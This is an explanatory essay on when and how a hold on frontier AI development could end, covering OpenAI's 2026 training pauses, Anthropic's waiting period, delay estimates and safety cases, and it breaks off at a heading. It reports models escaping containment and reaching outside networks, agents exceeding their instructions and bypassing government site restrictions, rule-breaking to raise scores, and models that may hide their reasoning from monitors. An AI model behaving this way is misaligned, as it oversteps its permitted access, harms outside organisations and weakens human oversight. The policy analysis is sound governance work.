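# When to end a hold on frontier AI capability, and how long one would need to last

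## What a capability hold is and what an exit rule must settle

A capability hold is a decision, by one AI developer or by many, to stop building AI systems more capable than the best existing ones so that safety work can catch up. The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories asked for a pause of at least six months. An exit rule sets out when developers may start again. It must settle what would show that the next generation of systems is safe enough to build, and whose judgment on that the rest of the world would accept.

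Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems at a given time can do, in any field. Developers raise it by scaling, which means adding computing power or data, training for longer or in better ways, and improving algorithms. Alignment is a separate property, which a system has if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is observing it. The case for a hold rests on the fear that developers are learning to build more capable systems faster than they are learning to align them or to check whether they are aligned.

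Pacing is a milder measure than a hold. Developers who pace the frontier limit how fast capability grows but let it go on growing.

A ban on deployment differs from a hold because it lets a company train a stronger model so long as it does not release it. Staff can then use that model to design its successor, outsiders can try to steal it, and if it is misaligned, it could do harm before any customer uses it. A hold prevents the stronger model from being built. Today's models stay in use, and researchers may keep studying them and making them more reliable. Better tools or more running time can make an existing model more capable without new training, so whoever imposes a hold has to say which improvements it covers.

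### The level at which to hold

Some who favour a hold would place it where AI systems already give real help with alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe by themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives the main reason in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so a hold that relied on them alone would have to last a very long time if the problem turned out to be hard. AI systems that could take over much of the research would get more of it done each month. *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's survey of a 2023 debate about pausing, adds that alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced systems to experiment on. A hold at too low a capability level would lose both the research help and the systems to study.

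This level is hard to find because developers may not know when they are one step away from a dangerous system. If they stop well short to be safe, they give up some of the help that made the level attractive. A model that is good at alignment research is also likely to be good at capability research, so developers would have to keep it from working on its successors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the plan outright. They expect superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, so they would use the hold to raise human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people. Carlsmith expects that route to take more than a decade if it depends on changes to biological brains, and he doubts that a hold would last that long.

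### Four questions for an exit rule

An exit criterion is a condition that must be met before anyone loosens or ends a hold. Carlsmith separates "red-lighting" (stopping dangerous development) from "green-lighting" (approving further development once it is safe enough). Some advocates of a hold want only red-lighting for now and would work out green-lighting once the situation is stable. Carlsmith grants that this may be the easiest plan to agree on, but he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that has no way to resume development. Anyone who wants to include green-lighting has four questions to answer.

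An exit rule must settle what kind of evidence counts and how strong it must be. Developers can offer a model's behaviour in tests, studies of its internal workings, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Test results are weaker evidence when a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it may be in a test, because it may then behave well only during the test. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would demand a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus, arguing that delay has its own downsides and the decision should weigh them.

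How long to wait depends on how much time the research needs and how long a hold can last before outsiders catch up. Some of the research time is serial, meaning that extra workers or computers cannot shorten it because each step needs the result of the last. To estimate how soon outsiders would catch up, Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project outside the hold with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over three halvings, or just over two years, to draw level with a leader that stands still. A project with a hundredth of the computing power needs between six and seven halvings, or about four and a half years. The estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months per halving, which puts the project with a tenth of the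 computing power anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years behind. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a hold because fewer people and machines would be working on them, though AI systems that do research could speed up progress. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could hold for at least a few years, but he is much less sure about decades.

An exit rule must settle who judges whether development can resume. The developer knows its own system best but also has the most to gain from resuming. Within one country, Carlsmith would have companies submit safety cases to a regulator that builds no AI itself, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they do not make. This is harder between rival states, because an international inspector would need to see a country's most valuable algorithms, and each government would suspect the inspector's staff of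 passing them on. Leaked algorithms would help any secret projects that had evaded the hold, which would shorten the time it could last.

An exit rule must also settle what happens if the evidence stays unclear, which depends on who bears the burden of proof. Unclear evidence prolongs the hold if developers must show that the next system is safe, and ends it if a regulator must show that the system is dangerous. A hold with an expiry date ends on that date, whatever researchers have found. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden on those who want to build, because its prohibition would stay until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. Evidence about alignment is seldom clear, so the rule for unclear evidence may decide more cases than the official standard does.

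### Relaxing a hold, ending it, and the two errors

An exit criterion can be either a relaxation condition, which raises the permitted limit by a step and continues the hold at the new level, or a termination condition, which ends the hold. For example, a regulator relaxes the hold when it accepts a safety case for one model slightly stronger than the current best, and the hold terminates if a legislature decides the limits are no longer needed and repeals them.

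Carlsmith prefers relaxing a hold in steps. His model is close to a responsible scaling policy, a developer's published commitment to meet stricter safety standards as its models grow more capable, with the restraint still in force at every new level. He thinks it misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers make a great deal of progress and after which the race resumes as before. A good reason to prefer short steps is that they require less extrapolation, since what researchers learn from one model is a fair guide to a slightly stronger one but a poor guide to a much stronger one. Short steps also leave less room for an overhang, the stock of unused computing power and algorithms that builds up during a hold and could cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The drawback is that whoever judges the steps must keep doing so for years and resist commercial and political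 pressure each time.

People applying any kind of exit condition can make two mistakes. They can end the hold too early, and developers then build a system that nobody can control, which may be irreversible. They can also hold too long, so that people go without the medicine and prosperity that safe advanced AI might have brought, the world stays exposed to other dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and less careful developers outside the hold gain ground.

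A stricter criterion makes it less likely that development resumes too early, but more likely that the hold lasts too long. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Carlsmith focuses on how fast the risk is falling. Even if the danger from AI is very high, holding for another year is worthwhile only if that year lowers the danger by more than the other risks people run while they wait. By the same reasoning, a longer hold achieves little once researchers have stopped learning anything useful, unless the plan is never to build the system.

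### From the 2023 letter to *Pacing the Frontier*

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, and more than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

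The letter thus sets a minimum length and a demanding standard but does not connect them. It does not cover what happens if the protocols are not ready after six months. Outside experts would audit the protocols, but the letter does not assign anyone to declare the pause over.

Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who already thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause. Companies would probably need longer than that to prepare their next large training run anyway, and chips would keep improving in the meantime, so that progress would resume with a jump. The alternatives had different endings built into them:

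- In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use up their lead. If their nearest rival is two years behind, they hold for slightly less than two years.
- A "regulatory" pause lasts until governments have set up an agency to examine new frontier models, and the agency then decides case by case.
- A total stop has no planned end. Even so, its supporters could hope for a few decades at most, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let almost anyone train a dangerous system.

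In most of these versions, the pause ends because of a date, a rival's progress, or the opening of an office, rather than evidence about alignment. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that the decision to lift one would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research, and that progress in countries outside the pause would set the deadline in practice. Matthew Barnett, another opponent, worried that a pause might never end, citing moratoria that began as temporary and became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

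By July 2026, people inside the frontier AI companies were also calling for some means of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,386 employees of these companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support work with other countries on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development across all the leading companies.

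The signatories want the option to buy time, but they did not ask anyone to stop or even slow down yet. The statement does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last, what condition would allow a return to full speed, or who would decide. That vagueness probably helped it gather signatures from rival companies, and the tools would be useful under almost any exit rule. Some signatories went a little further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that bad implementation could make things worse.

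### How fast the frontier is moving

Frontier AI is advancing quickly in late 2026, and at one leading company at least, AI itself appears to be the main reason for the recent acceleration. The evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found no bottleneck holding progress back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described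 signs that it might soon.

The figure of two is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

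Google, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress around the release of the model covered in its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The two findings concern different companies and different measures, so both may be right. If METR's central estimate holds, a developer that resumes too early at the new pace has about half as long as it once did to notice the mistake before the next gain of the same size.

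## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 and the terms on which training resumed

OpenAI paused part of its frontier training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for eleven days in September. The first pause covered only one kind of training. The second came closer to a capability hold by a single developer, because OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. Each time, the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

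### The two-week pause announced in August

Two events led to the first pause. In July, research models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills reached outside networks without permission, including the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The second event concerned Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. A Critical model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

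OpenAI had published an exit condition in advance. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard (quoted in Fortune, July 2026). In August, OpenAI announced a milder response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. The exit condition allows this because OpenAI can meet it by specifying safeguards, and OpenAI writes the specification. On 1 September, the company confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, which also covers the stronger safeguards for the model's release.

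The main account of the pause is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the newest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure computing environments, and safety and alignment jobs went first.

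OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates, so outsiders learned its length only afterwards. The pause probably lasted as long as it took to secure the research environments, test them against attack and extend the monitoring. OpenAI set no length for the pause on its largest run, which would wait for "more evidence of alignment". It did not say what kind of evidence it needed or how much.

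Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as keeping a promise. In remarks reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment, and he acknowledged that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be extremely confident that it understood and could measure what its models could do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Among the new safeguards, monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

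Anthropic had taken the opposite position a few days earlier, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own risk report.

### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in training again reached an outside network without permission. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August procedure, staff who received a highest-priority alert had to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was highest-priority, they overran the limit by about two hours.

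This pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, while ChatGPT and the service it sells to software developers continued as usual. The company announced the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. A few hours before the announcement, it had disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

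OpenAI did not say in advance how long the pause would last. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). TechSpot reports more specifically that OpenAI would first validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI made this public on 23 October, when it said it had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models.

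Instead of restarting the run that had caused the trouble, OpenAI decided to begin a new one with additional measures to improve alignment. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, helps explain this decision. It says the training rewards already penalised this kind of behaviour, and the model did it anyway. Closing the security gap would have contained the model but left the tendency in place. OpenAI therefore treated the incident as an alignment failure as well as a security failure, although it rated the incident less serious than the earlier ones. Whether a new run with more alignment training avoids the problem depends on why the penalty failed the first time.

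### What OpenAI changed before and after the restart

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them. It also blocked internet access during frontier training.

On 18 November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out the wider system that frontier models now pass through. The most detailed report of it is in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Some parts may have come into use after 1 October. The main ones are:

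- Frontier training runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing whether they can get around the isolation.
- Monitoring covers everything frontier models do in research. If the system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.
- A central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, whether or not the researcher who wrote the job built in a way to stop it.
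- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review examines both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

The halting system directly addresses the September failure, but its 35 seconds are not comparable to September's two and a half hours. The 35 seconds are counted from when the order to halt arrives, while most of the September delay came before that, when an alert was open and the run continued. The automatic stop is therefore the more important repair, but it is also the kind of mechanism that failed in September.

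### How much of the test concerned alignment

The test for resuming training was mostly about containment. To end the September pause, OpenAI had to repair its defences, then try to break them and fail. That result is evidence about whether a model can get out, but not about whether it would try. OpenAI also added alignment measures to the replacement run, but the published conditions for restarting did not require a model to achieve any alignment result first.

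Alignment had a larger role in August, at least on paper. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It was improving its automated scoring of models' behaviour to catch unsafe actions, training models to be more honest about what they had done, and trying to stop them from exploiting weaknesses in how it graded them. But a developer can make all three of these changes to its training method without knowing whether they worked. Only the largest run had a stated exit condition that depended on evidence of alignment.

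OpenAI has a reasonable argument for putting containment first. In the November document, it accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A model in training has not finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Some experiments are also far larger than anything a customer would run, such as OpenAI's example of a team of 10,000 agents working on a famous mathematics problem. Alignment tests matter more at the next stage, when staff use the model for real work and it gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Researchers also cannot test a model's alignment before the model exists, so a rule requiring full proof of alignment before any training could never be met.

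The weakness of this approach is that OpenAI has to establish containment again for each stronger model. In September it tested its defences against the strongest attacking agents it had, but the training that resumed after the defences passed was meant to produce stronger ones. The pass on 1 October is therefore good evidence that the defences can contain existing models, but weaker evidence that they can contain future ones.

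Monitoring helps fill that gap, but it depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's earlier research, cited by The Next Web, found that this technique misses some bad behaviour and that a model may learn to hide what it is trying to do. Pachocki said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Redwood Research, an AI safety group OpenAI brought in after the July incident, described the agents' behaviour as score-seeking, meaning that they broke rules to do well on the task in front of them. Redwood did not see a longer-term scheme. This is partly reassuring, because monitoring should work better against a model chasing a score than against one working patiently to deceive its overseers. But OpenAI also pointed to its reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, and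 it has resumed reinforcement learning. If the training itself teaches models to break rules for a higher score, better containment limits the damage without removing the cause.

### Whether an outsider could have checked

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Forlini wrote in August that it was difficult to say whether the new safeguards were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident. The company published its report on 26 August, eight days after announcing the pause, and METR and Redwood Research produced their own investigations. Those reports helped outsiders understand what had gone wrong, but they came too late to help them check the decision to end the two-week pause.

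The September condition was even harder to check because it referred to OpenAI's own confidence. Outsiders can't find out whether a company is confident enough in the way they can find out whether it has run a given test. They also had no chance to object before training resumed, because the announcement came three weeks after the restart.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes.

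The people who judged the evidence all worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The November system keeps the advisory group and board committee in these roles and places outside testing at the point of public release. How much internal expertise remained is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

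OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would at least give outsiders something specific to examine.

### What later incidents add

The September incident is the best evidence about the first exit test. About a month after OpenAI announced that it had hardened its research environments, another model got out, and the company considered the incident serious enough to pause training again. The August safeguards were therefore insufficient by OpenAI's own standard, but they did help. The monitoring caught the September model within 15 minutes, whereas agents had been active for months before the July incident without OpenAI's staff realising what they were doing.

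Later disclosures also suggest that OpenAI resumed training in August without knowing everything its models had already done. An agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents. Requiring a finished review of known and suspected incidents before training resumed would have lengthened the first pause, possibly by months. The company would also have learned how common the behaviour was, which matters more for judging alignment than whether one particular gap is closed.

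Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the first pause a positive sign and argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought the effort was legitimate, but he told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the news site ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI has since said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is part of its case for limits that all the leading developers would share.

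## Anthropic's waiting period and what a fixed delay buys

The simplest exit rule is a date. Developers stop an activity for a stated time and then resume, and nobody has to judge any evidence. Anthropic adopted two such measures in November 2026, and Dario Amodei announced them on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

The first is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that safety and security staff may use the new model from the start, and that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Because capability research continues with older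 models, the waiting period is a form of pacing and not a capability hold.

The second measure comes closer to a hold. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay will run longer if, come January, Anthropic thinks its work on safety and security has not advanced far enough. Anthropic itself decides whether its condition for starting has been met, much as OpenAI judged its own before its October restart.

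Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring. A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. The public cannot tell, though the outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit might be able to.

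Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and the government could also block unsafe models. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period until his competitors must. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally. Amodei's view of the competition helps explain why the wait he proposes for the law is longer than Anthropic's own. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he called even six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

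### How a wait turns into a delay

While a new model is held for 60 days, researchers keep working with the best model that has already completed its waiting period. They lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them, so the wait does not simply move every later event back by 60 days.

A formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, allows a rough calculation. It makes the speed of progress in AI software proportional to

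(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Suppose a new model doubles a company's research labour, counting people and AI together, while the company's computing power stays the same. Research then runs 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Work that takes 60 days with the old model would take 41 with the new one, so a 60-day wait sets the company back by about 19 days. A 14-day wait sets it back by a little over four days.

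The loss recurs with each generation of models and accumulates. Over six generations, the company would spend 360 days waiting and fall about 114 days behind. For Anthropic's rule, Häggström multiplies six generations by 14 days and gets 84 days, assuming that all progress stops during each wait. The formula above gives only about 27 days for the same six waits.

A fixed wait holds researchers back more as AI progress speeds up. If a new generation of models arrives once a year, a 60-day wait keeps researchers from the newest model for about a sixth of the time. If one arrives every 30 days, they are always two generations behind. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts this as an advantage because the rule slows development most in the fast scenarios the group considers most dangerous.

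Delaying a pretraining run is different, because researchers keep finding better algorithms while the run waits. If the run starts in January instead of November, it can use everything they learned in between. The next model arrives late but is better than it would have been, and its successors may arrive almost on the old schedule. The company's permanent loss is mostly the help the model would have given its researchers in the meantime, and whatever they would have learned from an earlier run.

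### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project estimates such delays with a simulation of AI research as a feedback loop. Human and AI labour combines with computing power for experiments to produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs produce more capable models, which then supply more of the labour. A waiting period weakens this last step because the AI labour has to come from older models.

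The estimates for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The table also includes a stronger measure, a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research, which Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
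|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Cap of 15% on capability research | The intelligence explosion, a runaway phase of AI-driven progress | About a year |

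Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60 to 90 day rule, he assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would let a company use a series of small improvements without waiting. The 14-day figures assume the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

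In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the simulation separately and looked at a later milestone, superintelligence. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Their results fit Lifland's but don't independently support them, because both come from the same simulation.

The estimate for the pretraining delay seems to conflict with Amodei's remark that Anthropic will not make up most of the six weeks, probably because the two refer to different things. Amodei was describing the schedule for one model, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. By then, later models may have made up nearly all the lost time. Lifland does think the simulation slightly understates the pretraining delay.

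The cap gains more time because it limits experiments, training runs and AI researchers together. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for serving customers. Under the cap, most of the computing power freed from capability research would go to customers and safety research. However, a percentage cap loosens as a company adds chips. If total computing power doubled every year, a company that cut capability research from 64% to 15% of the total would return to its original amount of research in about two years. Larsen and Dean call their estimate rough, and they think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

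In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate caps on AI R&D compute as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more later.

Whether a waiting period or a limit on computing power works better depends on what drives progress, and forecasters disagree about that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a rival model in which algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, and halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the length of task that AI can complete. A waiting period would achieve nothing in that model, because it makes no difference which AI system helps with the research. Tadepalli takes a position between the two. After counting the extra computing power a company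 would buy as its researchers became more productive, he attributes under half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. His estimate favours limits on computing power.

The simulation also leaves out what people do with the time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research without slowing capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this shift lowers it to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on his assumption that computing power used for safety research reliably produces knowledge that reduces the danger. If it does, a developer may gain more from expanding safety research than from delaying its next model.

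### A year or two, or many years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers used it for alignment. His proposed waiting period would provide only part of that time. Gould and Bostock's 126 days are about a third of a year, and in their results each additional day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. On those figures, with no other measures, a company would need a waiting period of about six months or more to gain one year.

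Amodei argues that extra time has become useful. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. These are good reasons to think that a month of alignment research is more useful now than it was in 2023, but they do not show that 12 or 24 months would be enough.

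Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He has allowed for AI's help with safety research, though he calls the companies' plans for using it nebulous. His estimate is also a judgment about research that nobody has done yet. His group's simulation cannot settle the question, because it forecasts how soon capability will arrive, not how long alignment will take.

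The two sides disagree mainly about whether a year is enough, and less about how much it would help. The AI Futures Project also expects the United States to reduce the risk substantially if it uses about a year of breathing room wisely. In the group's hypothetical example, strict domestic regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the country stays ahead of China. That would be a great reduction in Amodei's sense, but the remaining risk would still be very high. Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", whereas Lifland does not think a domestic slowdown can achieve that.

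The length of the delay determines who has to take part. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because many of its gains come from copying their models and algorithms. A delay of one or two years could therefore use up the whole lead, and one of many years would probably require China's agreement. Parrack (2026) is less worried about the lead, arguing in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power as China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international deal. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

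### Checking a time limit, and what happens when it expires

With a time limit, people don't have to agree on whether a model is aligned, because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that auditors under commercial pressure would therefore probably approve dangerous models.

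It is harder to check that a company has kept a model idle for those 60 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company file a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The waiting period would start on the filing date, and until it ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The company could still break the rule on computers that the auditor does not monitor. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that even a waiting period requires audited reports of how a company uses its computing power.

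A fixed period also ends whether or not anyone has finished the safety work. Two weeks may be enough to run a standard set of tests, but annawang points out that some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. Annawang would start with a 10-day wait and possibly raise it to 90 days as models become more capable.

Developers who know when a hold will end can prepare for it. During a wait they can design experiments and write the code, so that the new model has a full list of jobs to start on as soon as the wait ends. Before a pause in training they can generate large amounts of training data to use when it ends, as the AI Futures Project warns. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training to lead to unusually fast progress later. The limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and they must then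 be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. A fixed date meets the first condition and gives developers time to prepare to meet the second.

The danger is small for a 14-day wait that allows training to continue, and greater for a long halt to training with a fixed end. If an agency could extend the period, as in Amodei's proposal, the end would be harder to plan for, but the agency would need evidence about the model to decide when an extension was justified.

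## Safety cases as the condition for building the next model

The main alternative to a fixed date is to let developers build the next model only once they have made a safety case for it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers development as well as deployment, so a developer would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train before starting to train it.

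### The parts of a safety case

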